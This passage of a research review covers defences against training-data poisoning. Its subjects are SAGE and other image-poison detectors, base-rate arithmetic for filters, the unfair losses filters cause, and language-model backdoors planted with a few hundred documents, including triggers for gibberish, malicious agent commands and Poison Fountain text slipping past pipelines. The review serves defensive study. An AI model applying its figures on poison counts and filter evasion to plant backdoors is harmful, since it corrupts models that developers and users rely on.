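| Clean, from the attacked class | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.21 | Kept |
| The same clean image, with no verified clean images of its class | 0.6 | None | 0.2 | 0.95 | Removed |

The value of $\tau$ matters a lot. Han and colleagues give it as about 13 in one test and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same network. With 3.5, the poisoned image in the example would score only 0.38 and stay in the training data.

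### How SAGE compares with other defences

Han and colleagues tested three targeted clean-label attacks, each with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Feature collision makes the poisoned images resemble the target image inside the network. Bullseye polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images. Gradient matching makes the poisoned images change the model in the direction that misclassifies the target. The table gives results at the middle of three strengths of alteration. Each cell shows the number of poisoned images among those removed, then the attack success rate:

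| Defence | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 95% |
| SAGE | 497 of 769; 0% | 496 of 832; 0% | 480 of 897; 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 85 of 273; 10% | 176 of 363; 0% | 39 of 225; 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 42 of 1,000; 25% | 84 of 1,000; 35% | 51 of 1,000; 40% |
| EPIC | 454 of 9,190; 0% | 481 of 9,237; 15% | 60 of 20,174; 5% |

Across all three strengths, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. The clean images it removed made up at most about 1% of the clean data, though a larger share of the removed images would be clean if poison were rarer. Meta-Sift did badly, but Han and colleagues used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, although it was designed to select the highest-ranked ones.

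Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Its developers reported in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) that it found virtually all the poison from two attacks, given a suitable number of neighbours. In the SAGE tests it found between 4% and 44% of the poison, and did worst against gradient matching. A likely reason, given by De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), is that methods like Deep k-NN look at the network's last layer, where poison from gradient matching doesn't necessarily stand out.

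De Gaspari and colleagues compare each image with the average of every class at many layers of a neural network, and remove the image if it is closest to a class other than its own. Their method needs no verified records, but they designed it for developers who build on an existing network, and it relies on that network being robust.

EPIC removes records whose gradients become isolated from the others during training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which introduced EPIC, argues that only some poisoned records have much effect and that these are the ones that become isolated. That could explain how EPIC stopped most gradient-matching attacks while removing so few of the poisoned records, though removing 40% of the dataset may also have weakened the attacks.

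Deep k-NN's results raise a similar question, because at the weakest alteration it removed only 19 of the 500 gradient-matching images, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10%. Those 19 may have been the most harmful, or something about the retraining may have weakened the attack. Removing the same number of images at random would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include this test. SAGE's recall is therefore better evidence for the method than its attack success rate.

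On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE removed 187 images, including 126 of the 250 poisoned ones. EPIC removed about 40,000 of the 100,000 images, including 87 poisoned ones, and the attack success rate stayed at 30%.

SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors, which poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. The table shows how often images with the trigger still fooled the model. The last column gives the best result from another defence that kept accuracy above 90%:

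| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 81% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 56% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 76% |

SAGE was the best of these defences against three of the four attacks, but the attacks still succeeded often enough to be useful to an attacker who can try again with another image. Another defence, FLARE, reduced the attacks' success rate to 10% or less in every case, but the models' accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

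### What SAGE needs in order to work

Someone must already have found poisoned images from the same attack. If 1% of the data is poisoned, annotators who catch 14% of it would have to inspect about 1,400 images to find two. They would also wrongly flag about 130 clean images, so a forensic expert would have to work out which two were poisoned. A developer is more likely to find the first examples by investigating an attack that has already succeeded. SAGE can then help clean the data before retraining, but it can't prevent the first failure. Poison from a second, unrelated attack might also go unnoticed, because none of the verified examples would resemble it.

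The verified clean images also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images and needed about five verified poisons, instead of two, to find a comparable share of the remaining poisons. They report that SAGE removed 180 to 220 clean images when the classes were balanced, although their main results imply between 270 and 505. Taking two images per class requires 20 verified clean images for CIFAR-10 but 400 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

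Han and colleagues didn't test what happens when a poisoned image is mistakenly verified as clean. In the invented example, one mistake in the attacked class would lower the poisoned image's score from 0.93 to 0.65, so SAGE would still remove it. If both of the class's verified images were poisoned, the score would fall to just under 0.5 and SAGE would keep it. In the CIFAR-10 tests, about 10% of the attacked class was poisoned, so two images picked at random without any check would have only about a 1% chance of both being poisoned. That chance would be much higher if an attacker could influence which images the expert examines.

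Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but did not test any. An attacker could try to make an attack's poisoned images look more like clean ones or less like one another. To imitate clean images precisely, the attacker would need the network's parameters and would have to guess which images the expert will verify. Varying the poisoned images requires neither, and it undermines the assumption that two examples can represent the rest. Han and colleagues expect more varied poison to be less effective per image, but they haven't measured the difference.

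## Setting the cut-off and counting the legitimate data lost

A detector gives each record a score, and the developer chooses how high a score justifies removal. A stricter cut-off catches more poison but also discards more clean data. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) shows this for recordings of spoken commands. Sorting the recordings into fewer clusters removed more of the poison and more of the clean data. The results levelled off at around 1,000 clusters, where the defence removed 99.78% of the poison and 7.42% of the clean recordings. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how rare poison is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

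### Why rare poison defeats a good detector

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that made language models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

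Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 10 million, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 225 poisoned documents and flags about 100,000 clean ones. Precision is 0.2%, so a reviewer would read about 445 flagged documents for each poisoned one. In a test where 1% of the documents were poisoned, the same detector would have a precision of 48%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision can mislead when a test contains a larger share of attacks than real data does.

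For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only as many documents as it correctly catches. The false-positive rate would have to be

$$\frac{225}{9{,}999{,}750} \approx 0.002\%$$

or about one clean document in 44,000. Detectors for network intrusions face the same problem and are nowhere near that level. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, puts most of their false-positive rates at around one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000. Even one in 1,000 would give a precision of only 2.2% here.

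The detector would still have stopped this attack, because only 25 poisoned documents remain. But the attacker can send more. If a filter catches a share $r$ of the poison, an attacker who needs $N$ documents to get through has to send

$$\frac{N}{1-r}$$

An attacker must submit 2,500 documents if the filter has 90% recall, and 25,000 if it has 99%. *TARE* (2026) calls filtering a "constant-factor tax" because it multiplies the number of documents needed by a fixed amount, and treats neither number as a barrier on the web, where an extra document costs almost nothing. Filtering therefore works better alongside caps or deposits that make each extra document expensive.

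### When a record is worth removing

Low precision doesn't by itself make removal a mistake. Let $p_i$ be the probability that record $i$ is poisoned, $V$ the value of the record if it is clean, and $L$ the harm it does if it is poisoned and stays in. Removing it costs $(1-p_i)V$ on average, and keeping it costs $p_i L$. Removal is cheaper when $p_i L > (1-p_i)V$, which rearranges to

$$p_i > \frac{V}{V+L}$$

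Here are two cases with invented figures. The web page is one that the detector above has flagged.

| | Web page | Scan of a rare tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Value if clean, $V$ | $0.01 | $500 |
| Harm if poisoned, $L$ | $100 | $2,000 |
| Remove if the probability exceeds | 0.01% | 20% |
| Probability that it is poisoned | 0.22% | 5% |
| Average cost of keeping it | $0.22 | $100 |
| Average cost of removing it | $0.01 | $475 |
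| Cost of a reliable human review | $1 | $50 |

The developer should remove the web page, even though it is almost certainly clean, and keep the scan, which is over 20 times as likely to be poisoned.

$p_i$ is hard to know because a detector's score is not a probability. To convert the score into a probability, the developer needs to know how much of the collection is poisoned. If the collection contained 25 poisoned documents instead of 250, a flagged page would have a 0.02% chance of being poisoned, and if it contained none, the chance would be zero. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that some defences assume what share of the data is poisoned.

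The harm from one missed record depends on how many others the detector misses. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the 10th or the 1,000th poisoned document would have made no difference, but somewhere between 100 and 250, each extra document mattered a great deal. Clean records also vary in value. Another copy of a news story adds almost nothing, but the only photograph of a rare bird may be irreplaceable.

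Applying the rule to the whole filter can be easier. Losing 100,000 web pages worth a cent each costs $1,000. If a successful backdoor would cost the developer $1 million, the filter pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a successful backdoor by 0.1 percentage points.

### Removal, lower weight or human review

Reviewing the scan is the cheapest choice if the reviewer can recognise the poison. Reviewing all the flagged web pages at a minute each would take about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work. It would also catch little clean-label poison, since the professional annotators missed most of it. Review therefore suits small numbers of valuable records with visible signs of tampering.

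A lower weight looks like a natural compromise for doubtful records, but the arithmetic often doesn't favour it. If a record with weight $w$ does a share $w$ of the harm and provides a share $w$ of the value, its average cost is

$$w\,p_i L + (1-w)(1-p_i)V$$

The loss is linear in $w$, so it is always lowest at full weight or at zero. A partial weight is better only if harm falls faster than value as the weight is reduced. This can happen in simple models such as an average, where halving the weight of one false reading among many roughly halves the error and so cuts the squared error to about a quarter.

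In a deep neural network, a lower weight may have almost no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the class with more weight more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear link between the weights and how often a network predicted "dog". Removing some images of one class did have a lasting effect.

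The likely reason is that a large network can eventually fit every training record. A simple model has to get some records wrong, and the weights determine which ones, but they lose this role once a network fits every record. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a mathematical account of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they mislabeled 5% of the training images. That test is closer to poisoning, though they weighted whole classes rather than the mislabeled images.

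Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept some of their effect under L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. When they adapted a language model to detect paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers usually make three or four. A lower weight is therefore more reasonable for simple models and short training runs.

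A defence that removes most poisoned records may still fail against an attack that needs only a few. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) lists giving anonymous web text less weight as a possible defence. A developer might do this by using a random tenth of that text, so an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training data would have to publish 2,500. A filter with 90% recall would require the same number, but it would discard only 1% of the clean anonymous text, while random sampling would discard 90%.

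The developer could instead keep every document but give it a lower weight, which reduces its effect on the model. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that more clean text didn't dilute the poison. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned documents to learn the backdoor. Neither extra clean text nor a lower weight changes that number, but a lower weight makes each step smaller, so it might work better than dilution.

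When records are plentiful and easy to replace, removal is usually the better choice, because its effect doesn't wear off during training and losing any one record does little harm. This assumes the losses are spread evenly across the data.

### Who loses when unusual means suspicious

Filters remove some kinds of data more than others. The text studies below examined filters for offensive or low-quality writing, not poison detectors, but they show what can happen when software filters documents by their wording.

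Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four such filters on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words used to clean a well-known training set flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61% of those that mentioned women, 47% of those that mentioned men, and 99% of those that mentioned Central Americans. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary text because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged.

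By contrast, another filter flagged only 0.4% of the Central American sentences, and a list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people. Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure may not hold for the whole collection, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed on 85% of their judgments.

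There is also direct evidence from a poisoning defence. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested EPIC, which removes records with isolated gradients, on photographs of birds and of faces. In each dataset the rarest group, such as water birds photographed on land, lost images at about the same rate as the poison. The face classifier had to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. The accuracy figures below are from a backdoor attack on that classifier:

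| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, prevented from removing rare groups | 93.9% | 54.8% |
| EPIC as designed | 94.0% | 40.5% |

A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen no loss at all.

Giving rare groups extra weight can help a poisoning attack succeed. One common method trains a first model and then gives extra weight to the records that model gets wrong. On the face data, this method selected 97% of the blond men and almost all the poisoned records. The attack then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned records out of the group that got extra weight.

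Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, mislabeled poison is likely to have a higher loss than even the rarest legitimate group. A filter that starts with the highest-loss records would then remove the poison first, but the developer would have to know where to stop.

Filters can also remove a disproportionate share of text in some dialects. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 collections of training text. Of 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to remove text in this dialect than text in the English associated with white Americans. In C4, a large collection of web pages, a single list of banned words cut the total from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, but cut the documents classified as African American Language from about 447,000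 to 281,000, a loss of 37%. The true loss could be different because the classifier was unreliable: annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents they checked.

Before filtering, those documents made up 0.11% of the collection. Many poisoning tests use a poisoned share of 1%, so a detector tuned to find groups of that size or smaller could easily flag a dialect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models, tested the filters described in them, and also found that filtering out harmful text left vulnerable groups less well represented.

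### Attacks that hide in small groups

An attacker can exploit the resemblance between poison and rare data. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), the attacker wants the model to fail on one group of people or things but work normally on the rest. The simplest version of the attack adds mislabeled records that resemble that group. The attacker needs no trigger and no access to the inputs given to the finished model.

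In a test by Jagielski and colleagues on photographs of faces, 29 poisoned images raised the error on one group by 50 percentage points. In another, on census records, poisoning cut accuracy for Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. The defences gave uneven protection. TRIM, which discards the records with the largest errors, cut the damage to one group of faces from 48 percentage points to zero but increased it for another from 24 to 26, even though the researchers had set TRIM to the exact amount of poison in the data.

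Enough poisoned records can make the genuine ones look like the errors, as in the regression tests. In a small group, very few poisoned records are enough. If an attacker adds 30 mislabeled records to a group of 20 genuine ones, TRIM may discard the genuine ones.

Two defences designed for backdoors also did badly:

| Test | Defence | Poison caught | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
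|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22 points | 19 points |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 51 points | 48 points |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 51 points | 52 points |

Activation clustering, which looks for separate clusters in a network's internal representations, caught every poisoned face but removed so much legitimate data that the defense barely helped the group. On the film reviews, spectral signatures caught fewer poisoned reviews than random removal would have.

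Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning methods cannot defend themselves. The proof covers methods that choose a label for each group using only the records in that group, as nearest-neighbour classifiers roughly do. If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of $n$ records, an attack with fewer than $2\alpha n$ records is enough to change the result, with a probability of at least

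$$1 - e^{-\alpha n/2}$$

For a group that makes up one in 1,000 records in a dataset of 10,000, this means fewer than 20 poisoned records and a probability of at least 99.3%. The idea is that if half of a group's records have one label and half have the other, nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. *Fragile Giants* (2024) gives a similar proof for an attacker who changes the labels of existing records.

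Real models don't decide strictly group by group. Even when the attacker added two poisoned records for every genuine one in the group, accuracy never fell to zero. The proof also covers only defences that use no human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse and carefully labeled validation set could reveal an attack, but someone would have to know which groups to include. Checking provenance could also help if the mislabeled records came from a few identifiable sources.

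### A test protocol

Published tests rarely measure all of these losses, so a developer should test a defence before relying on it:

1. *Run it on clean data.* *GradSentry* (2026), a filter for text used to fine-tune language models, includes this test, and its results suggest that methods based on clustering may find a suspicious group even when there is no poison. The developer should also train a model on what remains. *TARE* objects that benchmarks usually compare a defended model with the model before poisoning, which doesn't isolate the cost of the defence.
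2. *Report removals by source and by group*, including newcomers, whose low reputation already counts against them. TraceGuard's uneven removals from a mixture of clean sources show why this matters. The groups should include clean data that resembles an attack. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a detector that raises an alarm when several retrieved documents push a language model towards the same answer. It raised false alarms for 13% of ordinary clean sets of documents, but for 39% of those in which several documents correctly agreed. The second figure comes from only 17 questions.
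3. *Add poison at realistic rates*, then measure recall, precision and attack success. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below the 0.002% in the earlier example, the developer needs about 130,000 clean records without a single false flag. That is more than the whole of CIFAR-10.
4. *Compare it with random removal.* The developer removes the same number of records at random, retrains, and compares attack success and the accuracy on each group. Defences tend to discard too much clean data, as Han and colleagues observe, and removing a large share of a dataset can weaken an attack by itself.
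5. *Repeat the test with an adaptive attacker*, who should be free to disguise the poison, hide it in a small group and send more of it. The developer can then report how many records the attacker needs with the defence and without it. *TARE* considers this ratio the most meaningful figure for a filter, and found no defence paper that reports it.

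## Checking web and crowdsourced text for language models

Developers of language models already filter and weight most of their training text to get readable, useful text from the web, not to find poison. An attacker's documents still have to pass the same filters.

### From web page to training text

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed web pages through the filters of Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text. Developers of other collections use similar steps, in roughly this order:

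1. *Crawling.* A program downloads web pages. About 97% of Dolma 3's documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
2. *Extraction.* Software removes menus, scripts and layout, and keeps the text.
3. *Rules.* Simple tests discard pages from blocked addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols.
4. *Language.* A classifier keeps pages that it rates more than 65% likely to be in English.
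5. *Quality.* Another classifier scores each page, and the developer discards pages below a cut-off that depends on the topic.
6. *Deduplication.* Software removes extra copies of the same document.
7. *Mixing.* The developer decides what share of the training text each source will supply.

Quality scores, deduplication and mixing all set record weights. A quality cut-off gives a page full weight or none, though a developer can also use the score itself as a weight. Deduplication cuts the weight of a text with ten copies to a tenth. Mixing sets how often the model reads each source. If a source contains $n_s$ words and supplies a share $\alpha_s$ of a training run of $T$ words, the model reads each of its documents this many times on average:

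$$\frac{\alpha_s T}{n_s}$$

Suppose a language model is trained on 1 trillion words, with 1% from an encyclopaedia of 5 billion words and 80% from a web crawl of 3 trillion words. It trains on every encyclopaedia article twice, but on only about a quarter of the web pages, once each. A poisoned article therefore appears in training 7.5 times as often, on average, as a poisoned web page, so favouring a source is safe only if it is harder to poison.

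Graf and colleagues measured how much poison would get through Dolma 3's filters. They took about 182,000 archived pages, found reader comments on 3.4% of them, and replaced those comments, in their own copies, with text an attacker might post. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The rules then kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, which leaves 5.5%. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, so the filters removed most of the poison only because they remove most pages of this kind.

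Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training data. Most of the failures would be on pages without comments. If the attacker skipped those, about 6,300 pages with comments would be enough, provided no moderator deleted anything.

Other steps can remove poison by accident. Text in automated advertisements never reached the training data, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two-thirds of the false claims.

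### Why 250 documents can be enough

The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in their 72 models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, published the study in October 2025. They trained models of four sizes, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained separate models on half and on twice as much text. For each of the eight combinations of size and amount of text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, with three runs for each number of documents.

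The test for the backdoor compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Two further experiments gave the same result. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples it had been trained on, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

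Souly and colleagues used simple backdoors and did not test whether they survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data for other backdoors too, but that the number needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a model use software tools in hidden ways. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and backdoors commonly worked only from about 1,000 examples.

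*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* addresses the question that Souly and colleagues left open. Its attack tried to make a model that operates a computer produce a malicious command, even though the developer's post-training was entirely clean. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the second trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

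Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% poison shifted the preference by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 2.6 afterwards. In their smallest model, a shift of 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning. So whether clean post-training removes poison depends on what the attacker planted.

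The share of poison still matters if the attacker only wants to make the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, their results roughly fit

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

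where $C$ and $a$ are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Adding clean text lowers $\varepsilon$, so it dilutes this kind of damage, but it offers little protection against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents.

### Poison too rare to stand out

A fixed number is bad news for defences that look for a group of unusual records. Suppose a share $p$ of the records lies $\delta$ standard deviations from the rest in one direction. The variance in that direction, normally 1, becomes

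$$1 + p(1-p)\delta^2$$

In the earlier example, 5% poison with a shift of 10 gives a variance of 5.75, which a filter can find. If 250 documents among 10 million have the same shift, the variance is 1.0025. Those documents would need a shift of more than 400 standard deviations to raise the variance to 5.75.

As the dataset grows, the poison becomes harder to find, while the attacker's work stays about the same. Per-contributor caps avoid this weakness because they limit the number of documents directly.

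### Poison Fountain

Since December 2025, a public web service called Poison Fountain has generated text and code with deliberate errors, meant for AI training data. Website operators who oppose AI can pass crawlers' requests to the service, so the crawlers collect its output instead of the real page. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of the service's responses and ran them through copies of the public filtering pipelines that developers use.

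Three annotators checked 322 of the responses and found at least one defect in 68%, such as a false fact, misuse of a real programming function or broken logic. The StarCoder2 code-filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the checked code samples, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% of those kept were defective, so the pipeline removed few of the defective samples.

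For text, the result depended on the pipeline. The table shows the share that each one kept:

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The C4 and FineWeb filters kept a larger share of the poison than of ordinary web pages, but only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. If nearly all the ordinary pages they kept were English, C4 kept about 54% of the English pages and FineWeb about 31%, so neither kept a larger share of the poison than of ordinary English pages.

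DCLM's quality classifier favoured Poison Fountain text over real English web pages. When Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier alone, 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text scored above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of the web pages. If one in 10,000 English pages came from Poison Fountain, filtering with the classifier alone would raise the share to almost four in 10,000. The full DCLM pipeline kept only one of the 968 Poison Fountain texts, but it also rejected nearly everything else, including 98.8% of a sample from FineWeb's finished dataset.

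Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, and no pipeline removed any of it for being wrong. Technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often than the poisoned text.

Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl. They did not train a model on the service's output, so they don't show how much harm it does. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, so deduplication doesn't remove it and a developer can't search for known copies.

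### Why a quality weight is not a poison detector

A quality classifier estimates how closely a page resembles text that the developer considers good. The score is weak evidence of whether the page is true or why somebody wrote it. A fluent manual with one reversed instruction can outscore an honest but clumsy forum post, and it then counts for more in training if the developer turns the scores into record weights.

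Rules about form have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues also studied tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense pages. They rebuilt one tarpit's page format and filled it with generated text, and FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, the pipeline kept 16.4%, although the text was equally meaningless in both versions.

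Filters did no better on three published sets of poisoned data: film reviews, computer code and examples of preferred chatbot answers. The share of poisoned records that passed the filters was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share for their clean counterparts, and in some tests it was higher.

Checking whether the content is correct would address the problem more directly, but it is hard to automate. Zhang and colleagues had six language models look for the same defects that human annotators looked for. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans.

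Checking where text came from can help when the source is known. The addresses of all three services whose output Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl were already public, so a developer could have blocked them. But blocking Poison Fountain's own address doesn't catch its output when an ordinary website serves it.

### Crowdsourced examples for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to check more closely, and some consist of conversations that users submitted. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes examples that make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. When they added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones, the share of these questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4% in one model.

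They then tried to find the poison in a set of mathematics examples. They ran three anomaly detectors, named CVDD, DATE and SIK, on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2%, which matched the true share of poison. Five of these nine settings caught nothing. The table shows the other four, along with a language model that judged whether each example was safe, relevant and respectful of privacy:

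| Detector | Part examined | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Answers | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD | Both | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DATE | Questions | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK | Answers | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Language model | Both | 4.1% | 1.7% |

The best setting still missed most of the poison, even though the researchers set the cut-off using the true share of poisoned examples. Judging by its figures, the language model flagged nearly 5% of all the examples and caught about as much poison as picking the same number at random would have.

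The 40% recall for DATE is misleading because Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running the detectors. Judging from the figures, only about five distinct poisoned questions were left, and DATE found two of them, so the attacker must have repeated the same few questions many times. Counting repeated questions from each contributor might have exposed the attack, but removing duplicates hid the repetition, and the detectors did not take into account who sent each example. An attacker who expected such a count could vary the wording.

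### A detector for automated curation

Developers of image models face a similar problem, because software now assembles many of their datasets. One such program starts with trusted images and searches the web for similar ones. An attacker can get an image into the dataset by making it resemble a trusted one.

In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) propose checking these datasets with a detector before training. They altered 500 photographs so that an existing classifier would misidentify most of them, and kept 500 normal ones. A pretrained network converted each image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to separate the two groups. Their best version learned from 100 of the 1,000 images and classified the other 900 correctly.

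Half of the test images were altered, a far larger share than in a web dataset. The detector raised no false alarms on about 450 normal images, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.7%, which would be far too high for a web dataset. The detector also learned from examples of one kind of alteration and did worse on another kind that makes smaller changes. Gupta and Passerone tested no text and did not train a model on the altered images. Their results show that the detector can recognise certain image alterations, but not that it prevents successful poisoning.

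### Weighting text by its source

Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance when processing training text. A developer could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see which comments are new. These measures don't depend on recognising poison, but Graf and colleagues did not test them. Removing all comments would also discard a lot of honest discussion.

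*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) shows how source weights can go wrong in retrieval. It tests a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company made for AI agents. The system stores past conversations and gives a language model the 15 entries that best match a new question. The attack added false entries to this memory and did not affect the model's training.

The poison consisted of 360 plainly worded false statements, 1.2% of all entries. Accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test flagged none of the false statements, since they contained no instructions.

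The system's other defence ranks entries partly by source. In simplified form, with $w_s$ and $w_t$ as the weights for similarity and trust, the score is

$$w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_t \times \text{trust}$$

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry ranks above one from the user's conversations when its similarity is higher by more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the product's normal weights of $w_s = 0.60$ for similarity and $w_t = 0.15$ for trust, the required lead is 0.175. The false statements repeated the wording of the questions and had a lead of 0.32, so source weighting made no significant difference.

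Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the required lead to 0.54, and tested three situations:

| Untrusted content | Accuracy without source weighting | Accuracy with the stronger weighting |
|---|---|---|
| False statements only | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False statements and a larger amount of harmless text | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The genuine evidence, with no false statements | 85.8% | 4.2% |

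In the second test, none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer, so pushing it down the ranking also removed distractions. In the third test, the evidence came from untrusted sources, and the system retrieved none of it. Karunanidhi concludes that a weight strong enough to stop the false statements also excludes honest untrusted sources. He suggests limiting how many of the retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources, but he has not built or tested this.

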